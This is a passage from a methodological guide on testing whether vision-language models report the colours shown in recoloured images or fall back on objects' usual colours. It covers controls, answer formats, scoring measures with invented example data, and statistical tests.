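The same exchange works with fruit, but if a red strawberry and a yellow banana trade colours, the model might call the strawberry "red" either because strawberries are usually red or because the banana beside it is now red. Making the strawberry blue and the banana purple avoids this ambiguity, provided the model names both shades reliably. Answering "red" for the strawberry then suggests reliance on its usual colour, while "purple" suggests a binding error, in which the model assigns the banana's colour to the strawberry.

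### Checking the abilities that a test assumes

A model can't return the usual colour of an object if it doesn't know that colour or doesn't recognise the object. Lee and colleagues therefore put each model through four tests, illustrated here by a picture of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword:

1. With an ordinary picture, the model must know that the statue holds a torch and not a sword.
2. With the altered picture, it must recognise that the statue is there and that an umbrella isn't.
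3. With the altered picture and a sentence that describes the change, it must accept that the statue holds a sword.
4. With the altered picture alone, it must say the same.

The last test counts only if the model has passed the others. Each test pairs a true statement with a false one, and the model must judge both correctly. Random guessing would pass a quarter of the time, and a model that calls everything true would never pass. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored zero on the first two tests, which suggests that it gave the same answer to every statement.

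The third test addresses another possible cause, a tendency to avoid answers that contradict common sense. If a model reads that the strawberry is blue and still answers "red", improving its visual perception won't fix the error.

Counting only the cases where a model passed the earlier tests can change how models rank. LLaVA-1.5-13B and InstructBLIP-7B passed the fourth test in almost the same share of all cases, 20.9% and 21.0%, but the figures were 42.0% and 14.6% when only those cases were counted. The last two figures cover different sets of cases, so some of the gap may reflect easier pictures. GPT-4o scored 89.8% on the same measure.

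Only 13 of the benchmark's 302 situations concern colour. GPT-4o passed the knowledge test for 10 of them and then scored 93.3% on the final test, while OmniLMM-12B passed 11 and scored 81.9%. The second test checks only whether a model can tell that an object is present, so a model that recognises a banana but can't read its colour would pass it, fail the fourth test, and be counted as relying on a language prior. A colour version should add the patch or the car to the second test.

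Frontera Del Valle interprets the difference between two conditions only if the model beats chance by at least 20 points in the easier one, because a model that can't do the task at all would show no difference whatever the cause.

### Wording and answer format

A test of colour reading should ask about "this strawberry" rather than strawberries in general, and add "in the picture" to make the reference clear. The plural is risky even when there are several strawberries, because a question about "the strawberries" differs by only one word from a question about "strawberries" but has a different correct answer.

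The general question is still useful for checking what the model knows. It is best to ask it without a picture, because Golovanevsky and colleagues found that a picture of a recoloured object often keeps the model from giving the usual colour, even when the question asks for it.

Asking the same question in several wordings shows whether a result depends on one phrase. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) keeps a set of pictures fixed, asks about them in four ways, and repeats the questions without the pictures. The last step matters because one wording may give away more of the answer than another.

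The answer format can have a larger effect than the wording. In the study with coloured squares, Qwen3-VL-4B had to choose among six colours, and Frontera Del Valle changed only how the question described them.

| How the options appeared | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Colour words | 84.4% |
| Numbered list of colour words | 83.8% |
| Hue angles, each with its colour word | 77.5% |
| Hue angles, with a key given once | 53.8% |
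| Hue angles alone | 21.8% |

Chance accuracy was 16.7%. Answering with a number barely lowered the model's accuracy, but describing the colours as hue angles lowered it by about 30 points. With angles, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B lost 24 and 20 points, while LLaVA-1.5-7B lost none. When the wrong colour word appeared beside each angle, Qwen3-VL-4B's answer matched the word 75.1% of the time and the angle 5.1%. Ordinary colour tests don't use hue angles, but the result shows that a model can identify a colour and still fail to report it in the required form.

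Even colour-word answers can be scored incorrectly. SmolVLM-2B seemed to be guessing because it answered "Green" while the scoring program looked for "green". One commercial model returned nothing in all ten calls because it used all eight of its allowed tokens on reasoning.

A list of options can help to diagnose errors if each wrong option corresponds to a different explanation. For the blue strawberry beside the green cup, the options could be blue, red, green and a colour that is neither in the picture nor usual for strawberries, such as brown. Answering "red" then suggests that the model relied on the usual colour of strawberries, "green" that it reported the cup's colour, and "brown" that it misread the colour or guessed. The order of the options should vary, and the list should include "none of these". Some questions should be open-ended, because a list can also prompt the model to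 give a colour it wouldn't otherwise have given.

### A minimal set of controls

One pair of fruits needs 34 requests, each in a separate conversation.

| Pictures | Questions | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry and banana, each in red, yellow and blue, beside a green cup | Colour of "this fruit"; colour, with the fruit named; what fruit it is | 18 |
| The same six pictures with the cup repainted black | Colour of "this fruit" | 6 |
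| A car and a patch, each in red, yellow and blue | Colour | 6 |
| No picture | "What colour is this strawberry?"; "What colour are most strawberries?"; the same for bananas | 4 |

The six fruit pictures cover the crossed design, the swaps between unusual colours, and the replacement of one object by another of the same colour. Greyscale pictures are unnecessary if the question is only whether an object's usual colour overrides the colour shown. A real test needs many pairs of objects, because one strawberry and one banana may be unusual in some way.

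A model may pass every check and still call the blue strawberry red, whether or not the question names the fruit. It can name blue on a car and a patch, report that strawberries are usually red, and recognise this one, and its answer doesn't change with the cup. The object-identity shortcut is then the best explanation, but these answers don't show where in the model it operates. Recognising the strawberry might weaken the encoding of its blue surface, or the model might encode the blue fully and the usual colour could override it later. The car test can't distinguish these possibilities because a car doesn't trigger the strawberry's association with red. Distinguishing them requires measurements inside the model.

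It is also unclear whether the category itself is responsible. The model may associate a seeded, glossy surface with red without first identifying a strawberry. Chen and colleagues found that in some encoders, probes predicted the usual colour well at layers where object recognition was still improving. A smooth strawberry-shaped object and a seeded ball would help separate shape from texture, though neither would be a normal strawberry.

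The model's interpretation of the question is harder to control. It may take "this strawberry" to mean strawberries in general, or attribute an odd colour to the lighting and report the fruit's presumed real colour. Adding "as it appears in the picture" makes both less likely. If adding those words changes the answer from "red" to "blue", the model could already read the colour, and the original error may have come from misunderstanding the question.

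## Scoring the test and allowing for chance

Each pair in a colour-swap test produces two answers, one for the original picture and one for the recoloured copy. The model may get both right, repeat its first answer, name the object's usual colour or make some other mistake, and no single score distinguishes all of these outcomes.

### Four measures and an invented data set

If the originals show objects in their usual colours, four rates describe the answers:

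unchanged-answer rate = pairs with the same answer to both pictures / all pairs

pair accuracy = pairs with a right answer to both pictures / all pairs

prior-following rate = copies given the object's usual colour / all copies

other-error rate = copies given any other wrong answer / all copies

The last two rates and the accuracy on the copies add up to 100%. The table shows these measures for 200 pairs invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

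| Answer to the original | Answer to the recoloured copy | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Usual colour (right) | New colour (right) | 140 |
| Usual colour (right) | Usual colour | 24 |
| Usual colour (right) | Some other colour | 16 |
| New colour (wrong) | New colour (right) | 2 |
| Some other colour | New colour (right) | 6 |
| Some other colour | Usual colour | 4 |
| Some other colour | The same wrong colour | 6 |
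| Some other colour | A different wrong colour | 2 |

The model is right about 180 originals (90%) and 148 copies (74%). It is right about both pictures in 140 pairs (70%) and gives the same answer for both pictures in 24 + 2 + 6 = 32 pairs (16%). It gives the usual colour for 24 + 4 = 28 copies (14%) and makes other errors on 16 + 6 + 2 = 24 copies (12%).

Accuracy on the copies doesn't show what caused the 52 errors, because a model would score 74% whether it named the usual colour in all 52 cases or in none.

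The unchanged-answer rate has different faults. It leaves out four copies for which the model named the usual colour, because the model had got the original wrong. It also counts eight pairs in which the model repeated some other colour, and its second answer was right in two of them. A model that picked colours at random would rarely repeat itself, so it would have a low rate without recognising any colours.

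Failed edits also raise the rate. Khanbayov and Kurban reviewed 100 recolourings and found that 16 were invisible. A model that detected colour changes exactly as people do would repeat its answer for those 16, so it would have the same 16% rate as the invented model.

### Which pairs to count

Researchers often exclude pairs in which the model got the original wrong, since it may not have recognised the object or learned the colour's name. Including questions that don't depend on colour is usually a mistake. The last column of the table adds 50 pairs with the question "What fruit is this?" The model names the fruit correctly in both images in 48 of these pairs, and only in the original in the other two.

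| Measure | All 200 pairs | 180 pairs with the original right | 200 pairs plus 50 fruit questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy right | 74.0% | 77.8% | 78.4% |
| Both right | 70.0% | 77.8% | 75.2% |
| Unchanged answer | 16.0% | 13.3% | 32.0% |
| Prior-following answer | 14.0% | 13.3% | 11.2% |
| Other error | 12.0% | 8.9% | 10.4% |

Including the fruit questions doubles the unchanged-answer rate, although the model answered nearly all of them correctly. It also lowers the prior-following rate because it adds pairs in which that error can't occur.

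Once the 20 pairs with a wrong first answer are excluded, the unchanged-answer and prior-following rates are identical, because the first answer in every remaining pair was the usual colour and repeating it counts towards both rates. The two rates can differ only with swaps between unusual colours, or with objects that have no single usual colour, such as cars.

Exclusion also keeps originals that the model got right by luck. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right about any picture, independently each time. Its accuracy on the originals it got right is 100%, but if it sees the same pictures again, it will get only about 90% of them right. A fall of that size after a colour swap would therefore not show that the swap had any effect. Exclusion also removes different pairs for different models, so it is best to publish the results with and without it.

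### The measures in PriVE-Bench and VisualFLIP

The two benchmarks would score the invented answers differently. For PriVE-Bench, Sun and colleagues label each answer to an edited picture "correct", "biased" (it gives what is usual) or "other". They then calculate three rates:

accuracy = correct answers / scored answers

prior-following error rate = biased answers / scored answers

other rate = other answers / scored answers

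The invented model would get 74%, 14% and 12%. For VisualFLIP, Zhu and colleagues use pair accuracy, here 70%, and what they call the collapse rate:

collapse rate = pairs with at least one right answer and the same answer twice / pairs with at least one right answer

The model gave at least one right answer in 188 pairs. In 26 of those it gave the same answer both times, so its collapse rate is 13.8%. The collapse rate is close to the prior-following rate of 14% only by coincidence. It omits the four pairs in which the model got the original wrong and then named the usual colour, and it includes the two in which the model gave the new colour both times.

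The prior-following rate only works when a question has a usual answer, as with strawberries. The collapse rate also works for cars and puzzles, and it stays the same if the original and the copy are swapped. But a low collapse rate doesn't mean a model is accurate. In VisualFLIP's attribute edits, Kimi K2.6 repeated its answer in 1.7% of the pairs that counted toward the rate, but it solved only 39.9% of all pairs.

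Missing answers affect the measures differently. Sun and colleagues leave failed requests out of the denominator and count unclear answers as "other". In VisualFLIP, an empty answer never matches another answer, so a model that often runs out of space before answering gets a lower collapse rate.

### Separating the effects of colour and object identity

The crossed design has a red and a yellow strawberry and a red and a yellow banana. Give each picture a score for how strongly the model favours "red" over "yellow", and call the four scores RS, YS, RB and YB (R and Y for the colour, S and B for the fruit). Then

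colour effect = [(RS − YS) + (RB − YB)] / 2

object effect = [(RS − RB) + (YS − YB)] / 2

interaction = (RS − YS) − (RB − YB)

The colour effect is the average change when only the colour changes, and the object effect is the average change when only the fruit does. The interaction measures how much larger the colour effect is for a strawberry than for a banana. A model that only reads colour shows no object effect, and one that only uses the fruit's category shows no colour effect.

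In this invented example, the model can answer only "red" or "yellow", and the yellow is pale. The score can be the probability of "red" or its log odds, log [p("red") / p("yellow")].

| Picture | Probability of "red" | Log odds of "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Red strawberry | 99.3% | 5 |
| Yellow strawberry | 50.0% | 0 |
| Red banana | 95.3% | 3 |
| Yellow banana | 11.9% | −2 |
| Colour effect | 66.3 points | 5 |
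| Object effect | 21.1 points | 2 |
| Interaction | −34.0 points | 0 |

Colour seems to matter much less for the strawberry when the results are given as probabilities. But changing yellow to red adds 5 to the log odds for both fruits, and changing the banana to a strawberry adds 2 in both colours. The apparent interaction arises because a probability can't exceed 100%, so the red strawberry's can't be much higher than the red banana's.

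If a model just adds its prior to the visible evidence, the log odds will show an object effect but no interaction between object and colour. If an interaction remains in the log odds, the object changes how much the visible colour affects the answer. This could happen because recognising the strawberry weakens the encoding of its colour, or because yellow is harder to see among its seeds.

If the researcher scores answers as right or wrong instead, the object effect from the table appears as an interaction between fruit and colour. The effect is the 21.1-point gap between average accuracy on the two usual combinations (93.7%) and on the two unusual ones (72.6%).

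A general preference for "red" adds the same amount to all four log odds, so it cancels out. If a commercial model doesn't provide probabilities, a researcher can estimate the log odds from the share of "red" answers over repeated runs, although the estimates are poor when the share is near 0 or 100%.

### How often answers change without a reason

Suppose a model ignores the colour of strawberries and answers "red" 60% of the time and "blue" 40% of the time, at random. Two of its answers will match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, so its answer will differ between the original and recoloured images in 48% of pairs, even though the colour swap has no effect on it. Asking the model twice about the original image would also give different answers 48% of the time, so the test needs this rate as a baseline.

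Even models that don't answer at random can change their answers after trivial edits to a picture. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, made 27 altered versions of each picture by shifting it up to 16 pixels sideways, padding or cropping it, shrinking it, rotating it by 30 degrees or writing text on it. Shifting one picture by two pixels changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer about whether it showed two monarch butterflies. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, ran similar tests on newer models. In the table, the Qwen3-VL-2B results come from the second study and the rest from the first.

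| Model | Shifted pictures with a changed answer | Images affected by at least one shift | Images affected by at least one edit of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 93% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.2% | 16.8% | 37.6% |

The 37.6% in the last row is too high to serve as a baseline for a colour swap. An image counts towards it if any of its many edits changed the answer, whereas a swap is a single edit. Those edits also include added text such as "Answer is X", which can mislead a model that follows written instructions. Text of this kind accounts for most of GPT-4o's 93%. The rates of 4 to 8% in the first column are a better guide.

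The changes are concentrated in a minority of images. Wani and colleagues shifted each image eight times. If each shift independently had a 6.2% chance of changing the answer, about 40% of images would have been affected at least once, but only 16.8% were. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that stable answers were more reliable. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 78.7% of the time overall, and 88% on images where no visual edit changed its answer.

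Small shifts corrected wrong answers nearly as often as they made right answers wrong. In one set of 3,500 images, Qwen3-VL-2B went from right to wrong 694 times and from wrong to right 618 times. Accuracy changed little, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed most of the instability.

The shifts made 4.0% of the right answers wrong. At that rate, about 7 of the 180 right answers in the invented data would become wrong without any change of colour. After the colour swap, 40 became wrong, so this kind of instability explains only a small part of those errors. A real test should measure the rate on its own pictures, for example by shifting each original a few pixels.

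### What an unchanged answer can hide

Wani and colleagues also measured how far the edits moved Qwen3-VL-2B's final-layer vectors. When they wrote a suggested answer on the picture, the model kept its original answer 81% of the time. Yet the vector for its generated response moved, on average, 78% of the typical distance between two unrelated images. Small shifts moved it only 4% as far.

This average includes cases in which the answer changed, and the vector also depends on how the model words its response. A vector taken before the model began to answer avoids the second problem. Its similarity to the original was 0.87 with text and 0.99 with small shifts, where 1 means the same direction.

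If a model answers "red" both before and after an object is changed from red to blue, the change may still have affected it. For example, the probability of "red" might have fallen from 99% to 55%. Recording the probabilities of the usual and new colours would show such a shift.

### Repeated runs

In *Mutual Colormap Dependence*, Vohra, Jiang and Xu (2026) showed models 64 chest X-rays in grey and in five colour schemes, and told them to ignore the colours. Each question asked about a medical finding, so the right answer stayed the same. The models answered three times per version. The researchers counted the X-rays for which at least one coloured version changed the majority answer. As a baseline, they used repeated answers to the grey version to estimate how many changes would occur by chance.

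| Model | X-rays with a changed majority answer | Range expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29 | 2–6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 2–7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 7–15 |

The last column shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro's changes were within the range expected by chance. Without that column, Gemini would look as sensitive to colour as GPT-5.4. However, a more sensitive test that used all the answers found a small effect of colour on Gemini.

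Setting the temperature to zero makes a model choose its most probable word each time, but it doesn't remove all variation. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran a text-only model, Llama-3.1 8B, twice with the same command at this setting. On 1.3% of about 25,000 questions, one run was scored right and the other wrong. They attribute such changes to rounding errors, which can depend on the hardware and on which requests the computer processes together.

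Running the same 200 pairs five times still gives a sample of only 200 pairs, so the usual approach is to average the runs for each picture before calculating the error margins. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using repeated answers or next-word probabilities to reduce noise, but advises against changing the temperature to do so.

### Different names for one colour

A scoring program needs a rule for whether "red" and "crimson" count as the same answer. VisualFLIP's program removes surrounding spaces, ignores capitalisation and compares the remaining text. This works for option letters, but it would count "grey" and "gray" as different colours.

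Suppose the invented model answered "crimson" for 6 of the 24 copies where it repeated the usual colour, red. A program that compared the words directly would report an unchanged-answer rate of 13% instead of 16%. If the program also counted "crimson" as some other colour, the prior-following rate would fall from 14% to 11% and the other-error rate would rise from 12% to 15%.

The researcher should fix a list of equivalent colour names before seeing the model's answers. Crimson and scarlet can count as red, and navy as blue. The plain-patch control can help with borderline shades such as turquoise. Grouping related names is safer when the old and new colours are far apart, as they are in the dataset by Golovanevsky and colleagues.

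Full sentences are harder to score, because a program that looks for the first colour word would score "This isn't a red strawberry, it's blue" as "red". Sun and colleagues used a second language model to score open-ended answers, giving it the question, the answer and the scoring rules but not the picture. GPT-4o-mini judged the commercial models and Qwen3-8B judged the open models, so some of the gap between the two groups could come from the judges. Using one judge for every model and checking a sample by hand would avoid this.

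### Testing a difference between paired answers

To quantify the comparison with cars, a researcher can pair each recoloured object with a car of the same new colour, then count how often the model gives the object's usual colour for the object and for the car.

Suppose the invented model gives the usual colour for 28 of the 200 objects, as before, and gives that same wrong colour for 6 of the matching cars. If it makes both errors in 2 pairs, it is wrong only on the object in 26 pairs and only on the car in 4.

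McNemar's test, which Kübler and colleagues adapted for comparing language models, uses only the 30 matches where the results differ. If identity made no difference, each would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of at least 26 heads in 30 tosses is about 1 in 34,000, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. This calculation tests for a difference in one direction only, which is reasonable if the researcher predicted that direction beforehand.

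The same test can compare accuracy before and after the swap. In the invented data, 40 answers went from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, a difference that is also very unlikely to be due to chance. But this would only show that the copies were harder, perhaps because the new colours were harder to name. The comparison with cars controls for this.

Treating paired answers as two separate samples usually makes the margin of error too wide. In an example from Kübler and colleagues, two models are each right about half the time and their scores differ on 10% of questions. Ignoring the pairing in this case would make the margin about 2.2 times as wide as it should be.

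Their formula for the test's sensitivity can also help choose a sample size. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, a study needs about 250 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference if 10% of pairs differ, and about 500 if 20% do. Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping questions whose scores are unlikely to change. This makes sense for detecting a difference, but a colour-swap test also estimates how often an error occurs, and dropping the stable pairs would distort that estimate.

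### Several pictures of one object

Suppose the 200 invented pairs come from ten photographs of each of 20 objects. A model with a strong prior about the colour of strawberries may fail on all ten strawberry pairs. The test then provides less information than it would if each pair showed a different, unrelated object.

With m pictures per object and a correlation r between results for the same object, the standard error grows by a factor of about

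√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

For m = 10 and r = 0.5, the factor is √5.5, or about 2.3. The standard error of the 14% prior-following rate rises from 2.5 to 5.8 points, and the 95% interval widens from about 9–19% to about 3–25%. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for paired and grouped comparisons, cites evidence that allowing for repeated answers to the same question can more than triple the standard error.

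A bootstrap can produce the interval without an estimate of r. The program draws 20 objects at random from the 20 in the test, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten pairs for each object it draws. It recalculates the rate and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting rates form the interval. Vohra and colleagues used this method to keep all the questions about each image together, but caution that intervals based on only 16 images are approximate. Adding new objects therefore helps more than adding photographs of the same ones.

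McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent, which they may not be with ten pictures per object. A safer method is to calculate the net difference for each object, then many times over reverse the signs of a random selection of these differences and add them all up. The p-value is the share of these trials with a total at least as large as the real one.

The full procedure also needs to be checked on a case where there is no real difference to find. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a test of this kind, in which both sets of answers come from the same model under the same conditions. For a colour-swap test, this means running the model twice on the original pictures and scoring one run as if it were the recoloured set, with the same right answers for both. If the analysis regularly shows a difference in accuracy, its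 error margins are too small.

### What a report should state

A report of a colour-swap test should give readers enough detail to recalculate the results. It should include:

- the exact models, dates, settings and number of runs, and whether the two pictures went in separate conversations
- the number of objects and of pictures per object, and the share of edits that people accepted
- the full wording of the questions, the answer format, the list of equivalent colour names and any judge model
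- a table of paired outcomes like the one for the 200 invented pairs, with missing answers on a separate line
- results with and without the pairs in which the model got the original wrong
- how often answers changed when the researchers repeated the question or made a harmless edit
- separate results for objects with and without a usual colour
- the colour effect, object effect and interaction, with the scale used and intervals that keep pictures of one object together
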